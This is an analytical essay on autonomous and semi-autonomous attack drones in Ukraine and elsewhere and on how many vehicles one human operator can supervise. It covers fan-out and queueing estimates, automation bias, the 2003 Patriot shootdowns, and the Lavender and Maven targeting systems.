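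War Room (2025) reports that both sides have adopted drones that pilots control through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, although countermeasures are already in development. The drone unreels the cable behind it as it flies. Its pilot can watch the target until impact and steer the drone away at the last moment, so this approach keeps more human control than any of the lost-link behaviours. However, the drone has to carry the cable, cannot fly farther than the cable's length, and may snag or break it.

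A fibre-optic attack drone might fall outside the American directive, which excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand and gives wire-guided ones as an example. The directive would apply once the drone had software that could take over from the pilot.

Ukraine has also developed such software. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way, with or without a signal. Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS) draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that the distance at which software could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. The software flies the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything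 that can kill more Russians*. At 100 km/h, that takes about 4 to 36 seconds.

Bondar reports that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that units often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two findings are consistent, since an army would use 5 to 10 drones per hit on average at the old rates and fewer than 1.5 at the new ones. Her summary that strikes became three to four times more likely to succeed is somewhat cautious, since a rise from 15 to 75 per cent would be fivefold.

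These numbers are best treated as rough, because some of the people Bondar interviewed make the equipment, and Ukrainian forces count on landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not on a precise point. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from resisting jamming, since guidance software also corrects for unskilled pilots. Bondar found that soldiers could learn to use the guided drones in 30 minutes to a day. Still, an army at war would find it hard to ignore even half the reported gain.

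Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Ukraine had not published a target, but Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, or about a million (Breaking Defense, 2025).

Under the directive, a drone like this is semi-autonomous as long as the pilot selects the target. Bondar found in 2025 that Ukrainian operators still decided whether to engage. The Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, is similar. Just Security reports that even earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, though operators usually steered them until the final dive.

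A human decision made 36 seconds before impact can still go out of date. A truck driving at 50 km/h covers 500 metres in that time and may reach a village. The pilot could not turn the drone away if the link had already failed.

Guidance over the last kilometre also does not help if jamming starts before the pilot can recognise the target. If jammers cover the last 5 km, for example, the video breaks up while a truck is still too far away to recognise, so the pilot cannot select it. The army then has to control the drone by cable, attack a place it chose in advance, accept the loss of the drone, or let the drone search for a target itself.

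### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025 shows how much a drone can do without a radio link, short of searching for targets itself. The quadcopters attacked deep inside Russia, where Ukraine could not count on a steady signal. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight path after losing contact, identify and prioritise targets with onboard software, and detonate on impact.

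If an operator selected a row of parked bombers as a target group and the software picked one of them, the weapon was semi-autonomous, because the directive allows software to rank targets that a person has already selected. If the software could have attacked any aircraft it recognised elsewhere on the airfield, it would be harder to say that the operator had selected the target.

Parked bombers are about the easiest case for letting a drone continue its attack after losing contact with its operator. They are military by nature, they stand still, and few civilians are likely to be near them. Continuing toward a truck on a public road is much riskier.

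### The V2U

Russia's V2U drone can find and attack targets without an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence. The Ukrainians think Russia made it navigate by camera because Ukrainian electronic warfare disrupts satellite navigation, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A drone that needs neither satellites nor a pilot can keep attacking where jamming would stop most others.

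Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. They also write in the same paper that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement seems to use a stricter standard, under which a person gives the machine a goal and it plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike. The V2U is probably an autonomous weapon by the directive's less demanding test.

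Most of what outsiders know about the V2U comes from Ukrainians who have taken captured drones apart. They can learn a lot about what the drone can do, but they have a harder time telling from wreckage how Russian units set it up for a particular flight. There also seem to be no public figures on how often it attacks the wrong target.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

When a drone has no radio link, nobody can stop it, but it may be continuing toward a target that a person selected or searching for a target. The absence of a link doesn't prove that the weapon chose its own target, though people often treat it as proof.

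According to Just Security, a UN report published in 2021 described the possible use of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, by Libyan government forces during the country's second civil war. The drones reportedly identified and attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

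Both accounts could be partly true. A manufacturer can design a drone for human control while its customer uses it differently, and an operator could have selected a convoy before the connection was lost. To settle this, investigators would need to know which mode the drones were in and what the operators saw before each attack. The public evidence shows neither, so the Kargu-2 is a weak example of the first autonomous attack on people, although it is often cited as one.

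### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

A report on 10 June 2026 made a more specific claim about Ukraine. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten Ukrainian drones cut their own communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The attack was a test carried out around the middle of 2024. The drones had a setting called "Terminator mode", in which they were meant to work without a radio link.

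If the story is true, no human selected the soldiers as targets, and the drones were autonomous weapons with humans out of the loop. But its only source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer who might benefit from a reputation for advanced drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement.

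The official position is not strong evidence against the story. Gerald Mako also says in his Small Wars Journal article that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, which is hard to reconcile with the guided drones it has been buying. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has since said that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Those tests, in 2026, targeted fuel storage and military equipment. Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. That agrees with Kokhanovskyy's account, although the article does not describe the attack and may be relying on the same story.

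Bondar's 2025 study concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield and that groups of cooperating drones existed only in small experiments. She could have missed a single test with ten drones, or it could have been one of those experiments.

For now the story is plausible but unproven, and better evidence may never appear. Mako points out that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it difficult to check whether an attack was lawful. The lack of records would also make it easier for a government to deny an attack or for a developer to exaggerate one.

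### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is much better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The victims were a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Russian operators sent the drone toward a petrol station. Near the end of the flight, software selected a target by itself, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get past a nearby building and exploded.

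The evidence suggests autonomous targeting. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone flew in a group of about six and that Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from them. Investigators found small commercial computers but no antennas for remote control. The computers were not encrypted, so investigators could see which kinds of object the software was meant to recognise and attack. The Kargu-2 case lacks this kind of evidence, which bears on how the weapon picked targets as well as on whether it had a radio link.

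Most of these findings come from Ukrainian officers and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the computers, but this doesn't establish what the software did. The Insider describes computers from the wreckage of other Russian drones, while Tom's Hardware describes some from this attack as well as from intact test drones. Investigators may therefore have inferred part of what this drone was doing from others like it.

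Even if all the findings are right, it is debatable whether the drone was autonomous in the directive's sense. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and other journalists called it autonomous. But if the operators chose that particular petrol station, the software may only have chosen which part of it to hit, as many guided missiles do. If they sent the drone to the general area to attack any propane tank it found, the software selected the target. International Business Times describes the operators as aiming for the station's general vicinity, while The Insider describes them as aiming for a specific station. The second account makes the drone look closer to semi-autonomous than the headlines suggest.

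The software's choice of target also did not directly cause the deaths. The drone hit an apartment building on the way, and the explosion killed people sheltering below. A pilot with a working video feed might have steered around the building, although a piloted drone that lost its signal might also have hit it. The case is therefore better evidence that flying armed drones over a city without supervision is dangerous than that software chooses the wrong targets. People, not the software, decided to send explosives toward a petrol station in a city, so an operator's approval of the final aim point would not by itself have made the attack lawful.

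Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* cites the case and the Chasiv Yar report as signs that people are already giving up parts of the targeting process.

### Pressure on other armies

Armies outside the war are drawing conclusions from it. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Britain's published 2022 policy does not require a person to choose every target, so the officials may have meant stricter internal rules.

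An opponent's jamming is a stronger reason to give up human control than the opponent's own indifference to it. Fibre-optic cables and automatic guidance over the last kilometre both reduce the effect of jamming while a person still chooses the target. The case for letting a drone search for its own targets is strongest where neither works, such as against moving vehicles far behind a jammed front line. However, the crew also knows least there about who else is on the road.

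## How many vehicles one person can control

A drone that needs a person's approval can wait a long time if that person is busy with other drones, even with a perfect radio link. Armies mostly avoid this today by assigning several people to each drone, but they would like one person to run many vehicles. How many one person can run depends on what each vehicle needs from that person.

### Neglect time and interaction time

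Olsen and Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah, worked out a simple way to estimate the limit in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They measured a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long it keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Its *interaction time* is how long an operator must then spend bringing it back up to standard. For the drone over the road, neglect time might end when its planned route turns out to cross an enemy air-defence site. Interaction time would include understanding the problem, choosing a new route and sending it.

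Suppose one operator looks after several identical vehicles, one at a time. When the operator finishes with the first vehicle, it can run alone for its neglect time, NT. Each of the others takes up one interaction time, IT, so the operator can deal with NT / IT of them before the first one needs attention again. Adding the first vehicle back in gives the *fan-out*, the number of vehicles one person can control:

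FO = NT / IT + 1

With a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, the operator can deal with four other vehicles while the first runs alone, so the fan-out is 5.

Researchers still use this estimate. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, used a version that divides the average time between a drone's requests by the time each request takes. In early tests, each drone needed its pilot about every 263 seconds, and a manual takeover lasted about 38 seconds, including 5 for the pilot to get oriented. If every request took that long, one pilot could manage about seven drones. The researchers instead used the average time for all kinds of request, and chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for their main experiment.

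The formula describes a best case, in which the operator never pauses and requests arrive one after another. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood also tested it on people who assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), returns diminished beyond about eight robots. Olsen and Wood suspected that this number depended heavily on the task.

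### Time lost waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the formula leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting for their operator. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. They added this wait time, WT, to the interaction time:

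FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each vehicle in the example waits 30 seconds per cycle, the fan-out drops from 5 to 120 / 60 + 1 = 3.

The correction fits best when the operator has failed to notice a problem, because those 30 seconds are lost. When a vehicle waits in a queue, the operator is using the time to help another one, so counting queue time in full gives a cautious estimate. That caution is reasonable if the waiting drone is flying toward an air-defence site.

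Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, nine of them reserve officer trainees or serving officers. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences, in two half-hour sessions with 7 or 13 events that forced a change of plan. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table of text. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

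On average, operators took 82 seconds to deal with a problem, and drones waited 35 seconds in queues. When an operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help, the delay averaged 264 seconds. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area. Including the delays cut the estimated number of drones one operator could control in the harder sessions by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software.

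The 36 per cent loss occurred with the version that fired automatically. Automatic firing did not remove the limit on how many vehicles one person could control, because the operator still had to notice when the plan no longer fitted the situation. Another version warned operators of busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but some became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed other problems. Only three people tested each version, which is too few to rank the designs with confidence. The simulator also compressed missions of several hours into 30 minutes, so the delays measured in seconds would not apply to real flights.

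### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

Cruise missiles fly themselves, so they should be easy to supervise in large numbers. But the Tactical Tomahawk can accept a new target during flight, so someone has to decide whether to redirect it. Cummings (2004) described a two-screen simulator for that job, with a map of the missiles and their targets on one screen.

In an experiment on the same task, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles to urgent targets while doing other work of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three performance measures and understood the situation less well. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

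The results also supported a rule of thumb that performance drops markedly once operators are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The basic fan-out formula leaves no slack, so the five vehicles in the example above would keep the operator busy 100 per cent of the time. Four vehicles would take up 80 per cent and three would take up 60 per cent, so the 70 per cent rule also gives a limit of three.

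### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US military's research agency, reached much higher numbers in its OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). Teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns on army training sites to find and deal with simulated enemies. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can, based on the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

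The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model. Adams told Oregon State University that commanders picked a "play" and made small adjustments, like a quarterback, rather than driving individual vehicles. To survey a building, for example, a commander selected the building and the tactic. Software then chose nearby drones with suitable cameras, and the drones planned their own routes and swapped places when their batteries ran low.

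Two commanders took turns, wearing sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. An algorithm used these readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. About 3 per cent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) counted as overload.

Overload depended less on the number of vehicles than one might expect. On the day that important visitors watched, the commander was overloaded in 16 per cent of the estimates from the first 35 minutes, while trying to get as many vehicles as possible moving and clear the traffic jams that followed. The longest unbroken overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the wireless network was failing and the commander was struggling to give orders to just 30 simulated vehicles. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when having to select vehicles by hand because the software could not be trusted to choose them.

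The figure of 100 needs some qualification, because the main single-commander sessions had 81 to 93 real vehicles, usually with simulated ones added, and the vehicles did not all move at once. The largest session had 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, but two commanders shared it. Both commanders had helped develop the system, so an ordinary soldier might have found it harder. Looking at the display was probably a large part of the job, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues had to estimate the visual workload from a model of another task.

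The operation also needed other people to change batteries, watch for accidents and look after the network. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another OFFSET swarm, lists five roles: a commander, an operator who turned the plan into tactics, an engineer who monitored the robots and their communications, a field operations officer and field support staff.

The trial's biggest limitation for the human-in-the-loop requirement is that nobody had to identify a real target. Printed codes stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives, and the software looked up each code in a list. The commanders did not study live video either, because the team had found it of little use outdoors in earlier exercises, when the images were poor and the vehicles often lost contact. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition might raise the workload. The trial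 is good evidence that one trained person can direct the movements of about a hundred vehicles, but hardly any evidence that the same person could approve their targets.

### When every drone asks at once

Average workload is a poor guide to how long a vehicle will wait for help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that ten robots learning tasks such as handling a test tube would keep one shared human helper busy only 8.5 to 31 per cent of the time, but cautioned that these averages give no upper limit on how many robots might need help at once.

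Suppose each drone in a fleet needs a 20-second decision from its operator about once every ten minutes, and these requests arrive at random. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator turns to a request, where *b* is the share of time the operator is busy:

average wait = 20 × b / (2 × (1 − b)) seconds

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait |
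|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 21 | 70% | 23 seconds |
| 27 | 90% | 90 seconds |

Almost doubling the fleet makes the wait nine times as long, which may help explain why operators struggle when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. One person could still run 21 drones this way if the requests were about movement, because a drone that needs a new route can usually circle for 23 seconds without harm.

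Requests to attack are much less likely to arrive at random times. Commanders often send drones in groups so that they reach the target together, and many cameras may pick up a convoy at once. If all 21 drones find a truck at the same moment and ask for approval, the operator does not get to the last request for 400 seconds. By then, a truck driving at 50 km/h has gone more than 5 km.

Now suppose each truck will be out of reach within 60 seconds. The operator has time for three decisions, so at most three drones can attack, even if 50 are sent, because the number of approvals depends only on the time available and the time each decision takes. The same arithmetic applied to the ship's officer who had to judge four missiles in turn.

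Better software can keep reducing the work of supervising movement. Drones that avoid each other and plan their own routes have longer neglect times, meaning they can be left unattended for longer, and commitments about the use of force don't restrict this kind of automation. A human-in-the-loop requirement, however, reserves the attack decision for a person. Software can help by zooming in on the target or listing nearby civilian buildings. Beyond that, the operator can only go faster by looking at each target for less time, and hurried people are more likely to accept whatever the software proposes.

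Putting the operator on the loop removes the queue but doesn't give the operator more time. If the 21 drones fire after 30 seconds unless someone vetoes the attack, the operator can finish checking one truck before the deadline. The army no longer loses targets because the operator is slow, as it does when a person must approve each attack, but the other 20 drones fire without a completed check.

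### Ways to shorten the queue

An army can require a single human decision for several drones. Rostec, Russia's state defence company, says it has tested a system in which one operator controls ten loitering munitions, drones that circle until they have a target and then dive on it. According to Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công*, a Vietnamese news report, one drone finds the target and sends its coordinates to the others, and the group attacks once the operator confirms.

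Approving a group's attack with a single decision works well if the target is one air-defence battery, because the operator only has to check one target and could take a minute to do it. It works badly if the group will attack ten separate trucks, because the operator would have to judge them all at once and might miss the one carrying flour. A mistake can also spread through the group. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes how Russia's V2U drones attack targets in order of priority, each watching the one ahead. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same.

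Software can also rank the requests so that the operator sees the most urgent or most valuable targets first. The operator still has time for only three decisions in the minute, but they are more likely to be the ones that matter. However, the ranking then largely determines which targets a person reviews at all. An army also has to choose what to rank by. Showing the most valuable targets first suits the attack, but showing the most doubtful ones first would make better use of the operator's judgment. Cummings and Mitchell's operators had trouble with recommended schedule changes, which suggests that people can fixate on whatever the software shows them.

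Sharing the requests among more people keeps the full check on each target. Seven operators could get through 21 requests in 60 seconds. But if the rest of the mission would keep one person busy 70 per cent of the time, seven would each be busy only 10 per cent of the time, and the army would lose most of the personnel savings it wanted from the swarm. A central pool of operators could serve several units that attack at different times, but every approval would then depend on a longer radio link.

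Sharing control also takes coordination. When the two OFFSET commanders split the town, one found that this lowered the workload and the other that it raised it, partly because they had to discuss what was happening near the boundary. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) tested ways for several people to share eight robots, with 28 participants, and concluded that some overlap in responsibilities might work better than strict specialisation because it gives a team flexibility and builds trust. That may hold for moving robots, but when two people can both approve an attack, it has to be clear afterwards which of them did.

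Finally, a commander can stagger the drones so that their requests arrive a few at a time. Three drones a minute would let the operator look at every truck for the full 20 seconds. But staggering them would also give the enemy more warning and let them shoot at the drones in small groups, when the reason for sending 21 may be to overwhelm the defences.

Staggering might also make the fleet easier to watch. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and then rate their workload. A swarm that had just grown by two to four drones felt no harder to watch than one that had stayed the same size, and sometimes felt easier. When the swarm grew by eight or more, that advantage faded and people made more mistakes.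 The effects were modest, and software could do most of this kind of monitoring. Hunt and colleagues also reject any universal limit on how many robots one person can manage, because the number varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

### Swarms in Ukraine, China and the West

Ukrainian companies have begun to field small swarms, including two described by The Straits Times. One of these, Pasika, made by Sine Engineering, lets drones fly by themselves to a chosen area and circle there until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. Automating the flight makes it easier for one person to control several drones, while leaving the choice of target to the operator. It also shortens each attack, since the drones are already nearby when the operator decides. A soldier in Ukraine's National Guard said it had been very effective against massed Russian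 assaults that might have moved too fast for individually launched drones.

Another Ukrainian firm, Swarmer, reportedly had its first combat success in September 2025, with one operator, a scout drone and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers then attack it automatically. With one scout, the operator rarely has more than one decision to make at a time, so they may be able to check each target as carefully as with a single drone. Swarmer says it has tested up to 25 drones together. A larger swarm would strain its operator only if it found several targets at once.

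The largest reported number comes from China. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes a system called Atlas, whose command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96 drones. The state broadcaster CCTV said one person controlled the fleet in its footage. In that footage, the system reportedly identified the command vehicle among three similar-looking targets by itself and sent drones after it. If that is accurate, the person supervised the attack but did not choose its target, which would make a ratio of 96 to one much easier to reach. All the information comes from Chinese state media and experts close to the state, and a staged demonstration is weak evidence of how an army would use the system in combat.

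Western developers are working toward similar ratios. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which aims to let drones work together under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* (2026). The Pentagon announced in November that it was developing software for one operator to control a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither report gives how many attack decisions the operator would face per minute, which would measure workload better than fleet size.

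## Whether human approval is a real check

When software proposes targets, human reviewers make attacks safer by rejecting the bad ones, so their value depends on how many mistakes the software makes and what share of them the reviewers catch. A reviewer who approves every target delays attacks without making them safer, and even reviewers with enough time to look at each target may miss a bad one.

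### When most alerts are false

Suppose software scans 10,000 vehicles on the roads behind an enemy's front line, and 100 of them are army trucks. The software finds 95 per cent of the army trucks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else:

- true alerts: 95% × 100 = 95
- false alerts: 5% × 9,900 = 495

Only 95 of the 590 alerts, about 16 per cent, are army trucks, even though the software classifies 95 per cent of vehicles correctly. There are more false alerts than true ones because the software checked far more civilian vehicles than army trucks. Statisticians call the share of real targets in the whole group the *base rate*, and people often overlook it.

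Suppose a reviewer looks at every alert, approves all the real army trucks and rejects 80 per cent of the false alerts. That prevents 396 wrong attacks, so the reviewer is well worth having. But 99 false alerts still get through, slightly more than the number of real trucks, so about half of the approved attacks would hit civilian vehicles.

The picture changes if real targets are common:

| Army trucks among 10,000 vehicles | True alerts | False alerts | False alerts the reviewer approves | Share of approved attacks that are wrong |
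|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 99 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 90 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 50 | 1% |

The same software and reviewer could therefore do well against an armoured column in a desert and terribly on a road full of commuters. Tests on a range where half the vehicles are targets will produce results like those in the bottom row, and a commander who relies on them in a city will be badly misled.

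The confidence scores that such software displays have the same problem. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, imagines a commander who receives a strike recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and a lawyer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander might read 0.94 as a 94 per cent chance that the target is real, but that would be correct only if engineers had calibrated the score on a similar mix of targets and civilians.

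If a second reviewer also caught 80 per cent of the remaining false alerts, about 20 would get through instead of 99. But the first reviewer probably approved those 99 because they looked like army trucks in the picture, and a second person looking at the same picture is likely to be fooled too. A view from another angle, or a call to someone who knows the road, would help more than a second review of the same picture.

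One person would need almost 20 hours to check 590 alerts at two minutes each. At 20 seconds each, it would take a little over three hours, but few people could reject 80 per cent of the false alerts at that speed.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine did not warn them.

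In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges that were always correct. Some also had a computer that gave prompts, which were usually right. When the computer failed to warn them of an event, they noticed it about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When it wrongly prompted them to act, they did so about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges showed that the prompt was wrong.

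The opposite error is to reject good advice. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred to rely on a person, even when they had seen the program do better. Distrust can also be deadly. The crew of the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 after believing a colleague's mistaken report of its altitude, although their displays showed the correct one.

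The best-known test in a military setting is an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The results also depended on the task's difficulty and how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

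The participants were members of the public, and people have become much more familiar with AI since then, so the study is weak evidence of how a trained crew would behave today. Its most useful finding for armies is probably that a short introduction to AI could make soldiers worse at judging it. Training would also have to teach them how the system fails.

In two later experiments, also in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. The participants saw a quick series of images with symbols marking each as an enemy or an ally, then one of the images again without its symbol, and had to remember which it was. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their minds in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent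 to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

Holbrook's task left participants unsure of their own memory, which makes advice more tempting, and the deaths were not real. But operators with a blurred picture and little time are also unsure of themselves, and Holbrook's participants saw nothing on the screen to indicate that the robot was guessing.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI, perhaps because they could tell which advice to ignore. If the same is true of targeting, human approval works best where soldiers are good at recognising the target themselves, and adds least where the software is much better.

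The machine's accuracy also affects how closely people check it. If 99 alerts in 100 are real, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time and soon learns that checking rarely seems worth the effort. If five alerts in six are false, the reviewer may start to dismiss the real ones. Soldiers who learned to work with a system in one setting may bring the wrong habits to another.

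### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. Ten days later another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18, after an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" while the system was still in automatic mode. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar, hurting no one, after the jet's instruments showed a radar locking on to it.

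In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile diving at the battery, because the jet's flight path fitted very broad criteria for such missiles. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the sky. Its crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

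A human was in the loop. The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and did not teach them to recognise false alarms or the particular weapons Iraq had. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions in a 2005 report on the Patriot. It noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. This is a simplification, since many of those flights never went near a Patriot.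 Engineers had designed the Patriot's automatic functions for heavy missile attacks, in which almost everything coming toward the battery would be hostile.

The board recommended involving operators more in running the battery, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. John Hawley, the Army psychologist, also blamed both how engineers had automated the system and how the Army had prepared its crews. He thought crews needed expertise in air defence as well as practice in the drills, because without that expertise they had no basis for disagreeing with the computer.

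Requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, since the firing crew approved the shot. It might have saved the F-18, because the officer in that case never meant to fire. Human approval is a much better safeguard against a machine that does something nobody ordered than against one that produces a convincing error.

### Lavender in Gaza

The Patriot crews were defending themselves against something they thought was about to hit them. Software can also propose people for an army to find and attack. The most disputed example is Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza.

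In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the army approved widespread use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man.

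If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. One officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 205 hours, or 17 12-hour days. Checking that a target is a man would have caught some errors, such as a phone that a militant had passed to his wife, but not the listing of a male civilian with the same name as a militant.

A 10 per cent error rate on the list means that one in ten people listed was flagged by mistake, not that the software wrongly flags 10 per cent of civilians. If the software had rated a million people, 3,700 mistakes would mean it had wrongly flagged fewer than 4 in every 1,000 civilians. Software can therefore classify nearly every civilian correctly and still put thousands of them on a list of people to kill.

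The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this. According to The Cove, the IDF acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and described the reported figures as "baseless in fact". The IDF said its systems help human analysts and do not replace them, and that an analyst has to examine each target independently.

Outsiders have no good way to settle this. The officers were anonymous and may have seen only part of the process, while the army has an obvious interest in defending its own account and has not published records that would let others check it. Both sides agree that people made the final decisions, but they disagree about what those people did before deciding, which the phrase "human in the loop" does not specify.

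The article on The Cove also cites the analyst Peter Layton, who argues that AI affects how people choose targets as well as how carefully they check them. He says it prioritises easy targets and things that can be counted, and encourages *action bias*, a preference for acting over waiting. A reviewer can reject a name, but the list has already determined whom the army considers that day.

### Maven and a thousand targets a day

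The American system most like this is Maven. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to military targeting and logistics. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, says every US combatant command now uses one of its main products, the Maven Smart System. The data company Palantir makes the system.

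Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images and intercepted signals, and helps staff turn possible targets into a list that commanders can approve. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a Palantir video that staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems, moving each detection by hand. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that tools such as Anthropic's Claude have also sifted data to flag potential targets.

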